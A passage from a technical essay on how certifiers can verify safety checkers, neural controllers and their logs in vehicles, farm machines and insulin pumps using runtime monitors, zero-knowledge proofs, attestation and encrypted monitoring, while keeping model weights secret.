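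Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the checker accepted the controller's evidence when the lane was clear. They then altered the controller to discard readings from thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The checker found the gaps and stopped the car. The checker had 32 lines of code, and the controller, which used no machine learning, had 2,162. The researchers proved the checker's code correct by hand and used an automated prover to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 readings.

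The proof covers only what the checker tests. In an earlier version of the work, Chow, Richmond and colleagues permitted a gap of 90 cm at a distance of 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. That rules out a car ahead but not a motorcycle. The checker also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A certifier could read these limits from the thresholds and decide whether they are acceptable, but could not do so from a neural network's weights.

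Evidence from cameras is weaker. Chow and colleagues had the controller submit an image with the lane lines it had found, and the checker tested whether the lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, the checker caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. But it also rejected lines that were faded or hidden behind other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels 5.6 m.

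In another test, they raised one strip of tape above the floor so that the camera saw two plausible lane lines. This imitated an incident in which a Tesla nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because it mistook a reflection for a lane line. A checker that combined the image with LiDAR detected that one line was not on the ground. However, the checker accepted the controller's estimate of the ground's position without evidence, so the part of the controller that produced this estimate remained in the trusted base.

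Certified control also restricts how the manufacturer builds the controller. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands does not produce separate evidence for the checker, so the manufacturer would have to add a component that does.

### Certificates that components exchange

In the cases so far, one manufacturer has built the whole system. But a farmer may connect a tractor to another company's baler, which then controls the tractor's speed and steering. Neither company wants to give the other its design, and there are too many possible combinations of machines to certify in advance.

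*WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) proposes that each component carry a conditional safety certificate, which states what the component guarantees and what it requires from other components. An independent body checks the safety argument before sale. When someone connects the machines, they evaluate the conditions, some of which depend on run-time evidence such as a temperature or a position.

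In the tractor example, the main danger is that the tractor starts moving by itself while someone is standing nearby. The agricultural safety standard grades protection against such faults, and level d is stricter than level c. A simplified certificate for the baler might offer three guarantees:

| The baler's guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Full automation anywhere | The tractor guarantees level d |
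| Full automation away from houses | The tractor guarantees level c, and the position data confirm a remote field |
| No automatic steering or starting from standstill | None |

Suppose the tractor guarantees level c. Next to a playground, the first two conditions fail, so the baler offers only the restricted mode. In a remote field, the second condition holds, so the baler can run fully automatically. If the position signal disappears, the baler returns to the restricted mode. The baler receives the tractor's safety level but no information about the software that achieves it.

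The companies first have to agree on a standard list of faults and safety levels. Schneider and colleagues warn that safe components can be unsafe in combination, so the baler's manufacturer has to analyse how the two machines interact. The position data must also be reliable, because a wrong map could permit full automation beside a school. A certificate also doesn't show when a tractor has drifted from its tested behaviour. The tractor's manufacturer could address this by guaranteeing level c only while a run-time checker is working and has found no fault.

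Conditional certificates are an early form of what Schneider and colleagues call a Digital Dependability Identity. This is a machine-readable assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. The manufacturer issues it at release and maintains it for the life of the product. The assurance case can leave out details to protect trade secrets. For example, if the tractor were updated, its manufacturer would revise the affected evidence, and the baler's manufacturer could see whether its own argument still held.

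Such continuous assurance cases are still mainly a research aim. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want manufacturers to keep versions of these interface contracts and revise them as the model, its training data and the operational evidence change, but they list certification over a product's whole life as an unsolved problem.

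### How a checker can fail

A checker depends on its sensors and its model of the physics. A signature proves which sensor produced a reading but not that the reading is right. A checker on the 737 MAX that read the same faulty sensor as MCAS would probably have approved the nose-down commands. A checker that required both angle-of-attack sensors to agree could have blocked them, but its designers would have had to foresee the fault.

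The critical assumption for the rover is its braking power. If worn brakes halved the deceleration, the braking distance at top speed would grow from 0.2 to 0.4 m. A rover that began to brake at 0.41 m would use up its whole safety margin and could touch the obstacle. Traces are useful here because a certifier can estimate the deceleration from a log of hard stops without learning anything about the steering.

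A cautious checker raises false alarms, and an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. With certified control, a bug in the controller's evidence can cause such a stop even when the road is clear. A better estimate of the recoverable region can reduce false alarms. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that on a simulated local power grid, its checker took control only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) pursues the related idea of constructing safe regions during operation. But according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers still have to design the switching rule for each use, so a certifier can't approve one rule for every product.

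If a retrained controller triggers the checker ten times as often as its predecessor, its behaviour has changed, even if every intervention succeeded. The manufacturer can report the number of interventions from the checker's log without revealing the complete traces, from which a certifier could infer the control law.

Some systems also lack a safe fallback. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't simply stop as a rover can. A car can hand over to its driver, but Jackson and colleagues note that people lose vigilance while a machine drives. For an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues chose a fallback that delivers no insulin, because a pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. In simulation, a deliberately undertrained controller violated the switching rule in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after retraining.

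That check covers only glucose below 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL), but the specified range also has an upper limit of 11 mmol/L (198 mg/dL). A pump that never delivered insulin would pass every time while the patient's glucose rose dangerously. The simulation also assumes that the checker has access to the patient's full physiological state, whereas a real pump measures only glucose and must estimate the rest. If a pump relied on a learned predictor to decide when to stop insulin, that predictor would be part of the trusted base. The manufacturer would need a separate, simpler trigger to keep the predictor secret and still offer this kind of guarantee.

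Other requirements apply to behavior over time rather than to single actions. Zhong and colleagues' supervisor can enforce some of these, such as a rule that narrows the permitted speed range once the motor has reached a certain speed. But suppose a pump must keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 70% of the time over three months. No single dose breaks that rule, and by the time a checker can detect that the pump will miss the target, it may be too late to prevent it. The certifier still needs traces to check requirements like this.

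### Proofs about the learned controller

A proof made in advance could show that the learned controller never needs correcting. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split such a proof into two parts:

ψ(N), and for every controller f, if ψ(f) then the whole system is safe.

The argument has two parts. The first is that the neural network's outputs have a certain property, which specialised software checks using the network's weights. The second concerns the rest of the system and holds for any controller with that property, so a certifier can check it without seeing the network.

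One of their examples is a car in a crosswind. Let x be the latest sensor reading of the car's sideways position, y the previous reading and u the change in sideways velocity that the network orders. The property is

|u + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25.

The car never leaves the road if the network has this property, the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. Unlike the Safe-visor guarantee, this one has no time limit. Most automated tools that use reachability analysis to analyse the network and the physics together also cover only limited periods. Daggitt and colleagues have extended the approach to a medical device whose state changes continuously.

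The first part of the proof still requires someone to run software on the secret weights. A manufacturer could avoid this by testing the inequality while the car drives. For example, if x is 1 and y is 0.5, u must lie between −2.75 and −0.25. If the network outputs 0, the checker can replace it with y − 2x, which always satisfies the inequality and here equals −1.5. The network and checker together therefore have property ψ, so the second part of the proof applies to them whatever the weights are. The certifier would see one line of arithmetic, but unlike an advance proof, this would not show how often the checker has to replace the network's output.

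Zheng and colleagues report that formal verification runs into severe problems of scale and specification when applied directly to foundation models in cyber-physical systems. These are large general-purpose networks, such as those that interpret both images and text. They propose verifying the interfaces around the model instead, and putting a Simplex checker between the controller and the machine. This is a research agenda, not a tested system. A checker that relies on the model's description of a street would also be wrong wherever that description is wrong, as with any other perception network.

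All these designs also assume that the controller cannot bypass or alter the checker. A certifier can examine the 32 lines and the wiring around them in a laboratory, but a car on the road may be running different code after an update. Even with encrypted monitoring, in which a checker works on data it cannot read, someone would still need to confirm which program the device is running.

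## Cryptographic evidence about a hidden model and the device that runs it

Confirming which program a device runs is harder for a learned controller, because the certifier has never seen its weights. Cryptography can tie such a controller to the evidence about it in four steps:

| Step | What it establishes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer commits to the weights | All later evidence concerns the same model | The manufacturer proves one property of one model and the next property of another |
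| It proves a property of them in zero knowledge | The committed model has that property | The certifier has a fixed model but knows nothing about it |
| Fielded devices attest to the software they run | The device loaded the committed model | The manufacturer proves a careful model safe and ships a different one |
| The devices sign their traces | The records came from those devices, unedited | The manufacturer rewrites or drops the bad weeks |

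Researchers have mostly worked on these steps separately, so a certifier also has to check that all the steps refer to the same model.

### Committing to the weights

The simplest commitment is a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same fingerprint. The manufacturer therefore can't swap the model later without the certifier noticing. Cryptographers call such a commitment binding.

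A commitment must also be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the file. A plain hash is not hiding if the secret has few possible values. For example, if a pump manufacturer published the hash of a guard that is a whole number from 60 to 180 mg/dL, anyone could hash all 121 possibilities and see which one matched. The manufacturer can prevent this by hashing the guard together with a long random number that it keeps secret.

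Neither property shows that the file contains the right model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a protocol in which the prover commits to a network's weights and to the output of every neuron, but it assumes that the commitment to the weights is correct. A certifier could make that assumption safer by asking for the commitment during the pre-sale assessment and linking it to the tested version. Every retrained model then needs a new commitment and new proofs.

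### How a network becomes a set of equations

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Here the manufacturer is the prover, the certifier is the verifier, and the model's weights are the secret data. The proof must be sound, meaning that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

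*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how current tools do this. The software turns the network's calculation into a long list of equations, called constraints, and the prover shows that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The equations work only with whole numbers, so the software first multiplies each weight by a scale and rounds the result, a step called quantization. With a scale of 1,024, a weight of 0.8137 becomes 833.

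Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, so the software has to divide the result. It expresses the division of v by B as

v = qB + r, with r at least 0 and less than B.

For v = 1,000 and B = 100, the only solution is q = 10 and r = 0. If a programmer forgets the limit on r, q = 3 and r = 700 is also a solution. A dishonest manufacturer could then use q = 3 in later steps and give the certifier a valid proof of an output that its network never produced. Xue and colleagues report that attackers have used missing constraints of this kind to forge transactions in deployed systems.

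The constraints are therefore part of the trusted base, and someone has to check them. The largest set Xue and colleagues examined had 25.3 million constraints. Their tool removed an average of a quarter of the constraints as redundant, which cut proving time by a third. It removes a constraint only when the remaining ones imply it, so it creates no new way to cheat.

### One output or a test score

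The narrowest useful claim is that the committed model produced one particular output from one particular input. According to Xue and colleagues, proving even this can take minutes to hours, and in recent benchmarks it took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the network. An insulin pump that takes a reading every five minutes makes 25,920 predictions in 90 days. At one minute per proof, proving all of them would take 18 days of computing for each patient.

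The certifier could instead pick a few predictions at random, or ask for proofs only after an incident. If a patient's glucose fell dangerously at night, the manufacturer could prove that the certified predictor would have produced the logged estimate from the logged readings. This proof would not show whether the estimate was accurate, but a failed proof would suggest that the pump was running something else.

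In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the trainer of a large language model commits to the model's weights and proves its score on public data under a stated measure, such as a loss function. The trainer can't substitute other weights, change the declared architecture or measure, or claim a score that the committed model does not reach. A pump maker could use a similar proof to show that a retrained predictor meets the error limit in an FDA-authorised change control plan, without giving the agency the predictor.

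The certifier should receive the commitment before releasing the test cases, because a manufacturer that sees the cases first can train the model on them and prove an excellent score that means very little. Each update should be tested on new cases. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent cases without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.1% for inputs of that kind. The proof guarantees only that the manufacturer calculated the score correctly, so the certifier is responsible for choosing cases that cover conditions such as a patient who has just been running.

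### Every input in a region

A test can miss an input that causes a failure. To rule that out, the manufacturer has to prove a property for every input in a region, such as all sets of readings within 5 mg/dL of a given set.

One way to do this is for the manufacturer to write the controller's rules and the feared violation as a list of logical statements and show that they can't all be true, a property called unsatisfiability. Suppose a pump has two rules: "if predicted glucose is low, the pump is off" and "if the pump is off, it delivers no insulin". The feared violation adds two statements: "predicted glucose is low" and "the pump delivers insulin". Since predicted glucose is low, the first rule implies that the pump is off, and the second then implies that it delivers no insulin. This contradicts the last statement, so the violation is impossible.

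A resolution proof is a list of steps, each combining two earlier statements, that a computer can check one by one. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) cites work from 2022 that checks resolution proofs in zero knowledge. Such a method could in principle let a manufacturer prove that its rules exclude a violation without disclosing the rules.

Exhaustive proofs of this kind are very long for neural networks. A common type of neuron, called a ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive (active) and zero otherwise (inactive). A network with 50 ReLUs has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about a million billion. FairProof, an earlier system, goes through the possible combinations to prove fairness, meaning that a characteristic such as race or gender does not change the network's decision. *Certified but Private* reports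 that FairProof can handle networks with only about 100 parameters (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that developed the Safe-visor supervisor).

Their own system, PANDA, avoids listing the combinations by using an established algorithm called CROWN. CROWN encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and combines the lines layer by layer until it has a limit on the network's output. Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3. Then

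z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.75.

The upper line meets the neuron's true output at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. PANDA's prover runs CROWN as usual, commits to the weights and all the lines, and then proves only that the lines are valid. For the upper line of a ReLU neuron, it needs to check only the two ends. For a curved function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), it is enough to check the two ends and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

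CROWN's straight-line bounds can be too loose. The output ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) never exceeds 1 over this range, but CROWN can show only that it never exceeds 2. A manufacturer could therefore prove a limit of 2.5 but not 1.5, although both hold. A failed proof is no evidence that the model is unsafe.

These are some of the results that Zhong and colleagues report, on one processor core:

| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
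|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition, one hidden layer of 20 neurons | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| Simulated lunar lander, two hidden layers of 64 | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |
| Digit recognition, three hidden layers of 1,024 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| The same with tanh neurons | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

The two largest networks have 2.9 million parameters each. On FairProof's benchmark, PANDA took about half as long as FairProof to generate proofs, but FairProof's proofs were smaller and faster to check. Keeping the weights private still adds a lot of computing time. A certifier that had the weights of the largest ReLU network could run CROWN itself in 0.44 seconds.

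Zhong and colleagues timed simplified versions of the protocols that do not hide the weights, and they estimate that full zero knowledge would lengthen proving by a small constant factor. PANDA also reveals the architecture, although a manufacturer could disguise it with dummy layers. The proof applies to the quantized network. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had confirmed for the original network, but no theorem guarantees that the two will always agree. Another system, Azkaban, has such a guarantee, but its proving is slower and its proofs are much larger.

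Each proof covers only one region, and a controller may need a great many proofs. For example, a glucose predictor might use the last six readings, each between 40 and 400 mg/dL. Dividing each reading's range into 36 intervals of 10 mg/dL gives 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, regions. At 23 seconds each, proving them all would take one core nearly 1,600 years. If glucose can change by at most 10 mg/dL between readings, each reading must lie in the same interval as the one before or in a neighbouring one. At most 36 × 3⁵ = 8,748 regions then remain, and proving them takes about 55 hours.

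PANDA could also fill a gap in Daggitt and colleagues' proof about a car in a crosswind, which required someone to run software on the secret weights. Their condition, |u + 2x − y| < 1.25, limits a combination of the network's output u and its inputs x and y. If the manufacturer adds neurons that pass x and y through to the output, the condition takes a form that PANDA accepts. Proving it with the inputs divided into 169 squares would take about 1.7 hours at the speed of the lunar lander proof, if CROWN's linear bounds were tight enough in every square.

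### Proven networks and real ones

PANDA can already handle networks with as many parameters as some real controllers. Each network in a well-known set for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. That is about 13,000 parameters, less than a two-hundredth of PANDA's maximum. The networks' depth might still be a problem, because the straight-line bounds usually become looser with each layer.

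Perception networks are harder to check because their layers can be much wider. PilotNet, which Nvidia engineers built in 2016 to steer a car from camera images, has only about 250,000 parameters. But it applies the same few weights all over the image, so its first layer has about 73,000 neurons, 71 times as many as any layer in PANDA's largest test. CROWN's running time grows with the cube of a layer's width, so a version that ignored the repeated weights would take roughly 360,000 times as long on layers that wide, or more than two years instead of four minutes. Software designed for image networks could be far faster, but the PANDA results are for networks that connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer.

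Many perception networks are also much larger than PilotNet. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network from 2015, has about 25 million parameters, and the foundation models that some researchers want to put in vehicles have billions. I therefore expect region proofs to become practical for dose calculators and steering laws well before they do for pedestrian detection.

### Showing which model a device runs

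A proof about a model in the manufacturer's office says nothing about the pump on a patient's belt. Remote attestation is meant to connect the two, usually as follows:

1. When the device starts, protected hardware hashes the software and the weights before they run.
2. The certifier sends the device a new random number.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that the chip maker put inside it.
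4. The certifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it approved.

The random number prevents the device from replaying an old report. A car's software identification number has no such protection.

The certifier has to trust that the chip maker protected the keys and that the chip can resist an owner who has plenty of time to open the device and attack it. The usual report describes the software at start-up, so it can miss a later intrusion. It also describes only one processor, so a manufacturer could install a chip that runs the certified model and connect the pump's motor to another chip that runs something else. The certifier therefore needs to take a few devices apart and trace the wiring.

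The proof and the attestation may also cover different weights. A system like PANDA commits to quantized weights, while the device may store and use the original decimals. The two fingerprints would then differ even if the manufacturer were honest, and the proof would apply to slightly different numbers from those that set the dose. The cleanest solution is for the device to run the quantized network. A laboratory or a further proof would still have to confirm that the attested file contains the committed weights.

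*Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SFAIR, a system that combines protected hardware with repeated testing. SFAIR scores an AI system before deployment and at intervals afterwards, then compares the results. It chooses test inputs and times at random and disguises the inputs, because a system that detected a test could replay memorised answers. This addresses the Volkswagen problem more directly than attestation does. SFAIR relies on AMD processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory and internal state, so it suits a model in a data centre better than one in a pump.

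### Detecting a changed module

Regulators of measuring instruments already have to detect software changes. EU law requires instruments such as taximeters to identify their software and keep evidence of any intervention. Esche, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Germany's national metrology institute, explain in *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules* that an update must either break a physical seal or leave a permanent entry in a logbook.

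For neural networks, the International Organization of Legal Metrology's 2023 guidance suggests a version number for the architecture and a hash of the weights in a fixed order. If the network learns in use, the operator stores each new set of weights outside the device so that an inspector can later reconstruct the version that produced a disputed measurement. The hash reveals any change, however small, but not whether the change matters. The stored files also grow with every learning cycle. To check a result, the inspector needs the weights.

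Esche and colleagues propose a method that works without the weights. During an initial period, a second model, the monitor, learns to predict the module's outputs from its inputs. It then compares its predictions with the module's outputs over a sliding window. If its accuracy falls too far (by more than 3% in their experiments), it issues a warning. Otherwise it learns from the latest example and continues.

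This is a kind of model mining, so it can also miss rare events. Suppose the monitor initially predicts 95% of outputs correctly and gives a warning if accuracy falls to 92%. If an update changes the module's behaviour in 1% of cases, accuracy falls to about 94% and there is no warning. A monitor that keeps learning may also miss slow drift, because it can drift along with the module. A certifier could guard against this by also comparing the module with a frozen copy of the original monitor. For a device that should never change between approved updates, checking a hash is simpler and stricter.

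### Traces that nobody can edit quietly

A manufacturer with a perfect proof and an honest chip could still delete the week in which a pump misbehaved. Signed logs make this difficult. The device combines each new record with the previous fingerprint and hashes the result:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ),

where H is the hash function. It then signs hₜ. Altering or removing one record changes every later fingerprint.

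Someone who cuts off the last three days of the chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The device should therefore send its latest fingerprint to the certifier at fixed times, perhaps once a day. A fingerprint is typically 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the 288 glucose readings behind it. Months later, the certifier can choose a day at random and ask for its records. It recalculates the chain from the previous day's fingerprint and checks whether the result matches the fingerprint it received for the chosen day, without needing any other day's records. A missing fingerprint would at least show that the device had stopped reporting.

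This only works if the signing key stays inside the device. A manufacturer that holds a copy can fabricate an entire history if it does so before the daily deadline. The sensor should also sign its readings before the manufacturer's software handles them, because otherwise the log may contain false readings generated by that software.

### Checking a requirement on encrypted data

An authentic trace can reveal the control law, and a patient's trace is also private. Encrypted monitoring lets a certifier check a requirement without reading the trace. The certifier may also want to keep the requirement secret, so that the manufacturer cannot design the product to pass one test.

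*Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) presents the first protocol that hides both the device's readings and the requirement they are checked against while readings are still arriving. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. The device encrypts each glucose reading as nine binary digits and sends them to a server. The server represents the requirement as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each digit. The server can't see which state the automaton is in, so for every possible state it uses the encrypted digit to select between the result for a 0 and the result for a 1.

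An earlier method worked through the data from last to first and so needed the complete log. Banno and colleagues offer two ways around this. Reverse turns the automaton around so that it can read the data forwards, and Block processes the readings in small groups. They tested both on glucose readings from a simulated patient, one a minute:

| Requirement | States | States after reversal | Reverse, per reading | Block, per reading |
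|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose stays at or above 70 from minute 100 to minute 700 | 10,524 | 2,712,974 | 22.2 s | 0.18 s |
| After a very low reading, glucose recovers within 25 minutes | 237 | 237 | 0.004 s | 0.21 s |
| After a high reading, glucose recovers within 25 minutes | 390 | 390 | 0.005 s | 0.21 s |

The slowest case took 24 seconds, well within the minute between readings. For another requirement, the reversed automaton was too large for the computer's memory, but Block processed each reading in 0.05 seconds. Encrypting one reading took 0.04 seconds on a small computer with special encryption hardware and 1.5 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4 without it.

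That protocol compares readings only with fixed limits. A safe distance between cars depends on both cars' speeds, so the server has to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Waga, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2024) adds this by combining two encryption schemes, one suited to arithmetic and the other to logic. With the better algorithm for each requirement, processing a reading took less than 0.55 seconds, both for glucose and for a rule on vehicle distances. That is fast enough for a pump. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 16 metres in the 0.51 seconds that the distance rule took, so Waga and colleagues suggest using the protocol to alert drivers.

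Neither protocol gives a certifier what it needs, because the result goes to whoever holds the decryption key. In Banno and colleagues' protocol, the monitored device holds that key, so the manufacturer, not the certifier, would learn that its pump had broken a rule. In Henzinger and colleagues' protocol, the certifier instead learns one bit per step, which shows whether the requirement still holds, and never sees the readings. In one version both sides know the requirement, and in the other only the certifier does.

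The protocol builds on garbled circuits. Suppose a single logic gate determines whether an alarm should sound, based on whether glucose is low and the pump is delivering insulin. The gate's truth table has four rows, one for each combination of yes and no. The device encrypts the answer in each row with a different pair of keys and shuffles the rows. The certifier receives only the two keys that match the actual conditions, so it can decrypt one row and read the answer but can't tell which combination produced it. A real requirement needs thousands of gates, whose hidden outputs are keys for the next gates. On the glucose requirements from 2022, the protocol took at most a few hundred milliseconds per reading.

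*Monitoring in the Dark* (Koll, Hang and colleagues, 2025) uses garbled circuits to reveal a number instead of a bit. This number, called robustness, measures how close the trace came to a violation. If glucose must stay above 70 and its lowest value was 74, the robustness is 4. Robustness is more informative than a bit, but it can also leak more. A certifier free to choose any formula might choose one that tests a single moment, and the robustness would then reveal the reading at that moment. By repeating this, the certifier could extract the whole trace. The manufacturer can't object to an improper formula if the formula is secret. An independent body could approve the list of requirements in advance and hold the certifier to it with a cryptographic commitment.

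*Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) presents the fastest recent design, which splits the certifier's role. The device divides each reading among three computers. For a reading of 140, it might pick 87 and 201 at random and calculate a third number, 108, so that the three add up to 140 plus a multiple of 256. Each piece alone looks random. The computers can add readings by adding their own pieces, but they exchange messages to multiply or compare them. At each step they combine their results to reveal only whether the requirement has failed.

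Processing a glucose reading took 0.08 seconds. On benchmarks for office doors and software locks, each step took between 0.07 and 1.3 seconds, while Karimi and colleagues cite at least 18 seconds for comparable requirements under the protocol by Henzinger and colleagues. To reach these speeds, the experiments make another assumption about trust, which is that no two of the three computers pool their data. A certifier, a hospital and a patients' association could each run one of the computers.

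The protocols from 2025 and 2026 also assume that every party follows the rules, even if it tries to learn more than it should. That assumption is hard to justify for a company under investigation. Even a protocol that withstood cheating would accept an invented trace, because encryption does not check whether the data is true. One remedy is for the sensor itself to encrypt or split each reading before the manufacturer's software can change it.

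With encrypted monitoring, a certifier that receives one bit every five minutes can't mine an automaton, which protects the control law. But it also can't notice an undeclared mode, as it could with open traces, because it learns only the results of the checks it thought to request.

### Specifications, environments and sensors

A proof's usefulness depends on the property it proves. For a dose calculator, that property can be a clear numerical limit, such as "never more than 3 units per hour when glucose is below 100". For pedestrian detection, nobody can write a formula that covers all images containing a pedestrian. PANDA can prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph leave the network's answer the same, but a child in an unfamiliar coat changes the image far more than that. If the original answer was wrong, the proof shows only that the network gives the same wrong answer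 after small changes.

The 737 MAX shows both the use and the limits of such evidence. Suppose Boeing had committed to the MCAS code and proved that it never moved the stabilizer by more than 0.6 degrees. After the redesign, Boeing could not have produced that proof for the new code, and the certifier would have known that the function had changed. But Boeing could have proved the new limit of 2.5 degrees, and attestation would have confirmed that every aircraft ran the approved program. None of these checks would have caught the reliance on one sensor at a time unless someone had written a requirement about it.

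Proofs about the whole system also depend on a model of the world. The reduction from 2.2 billion regions to 8,748 assumes that glucose never changes by more than 10 mg/dL between readings. If a patient's glucose falls faster than that, the proof does not cover the predictor, even if the cryptography is sound. The crosswind proof also assumes a limit on changes in the wind. Traces can show whether such assumptions hold in use, and a certifier could add each one to the requirements that encrypted monitoring checks.

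Sensors are the weakest point, because no later step checks their readings. If a patient sleeps on a glucose sensor, the pressure can make it read too low. The sensor still signs the false value, the log preserves it, and the manufacturer can prove that the certified model responded to it as designed, even though a finger-prick blood test would reveal the error within a minute.
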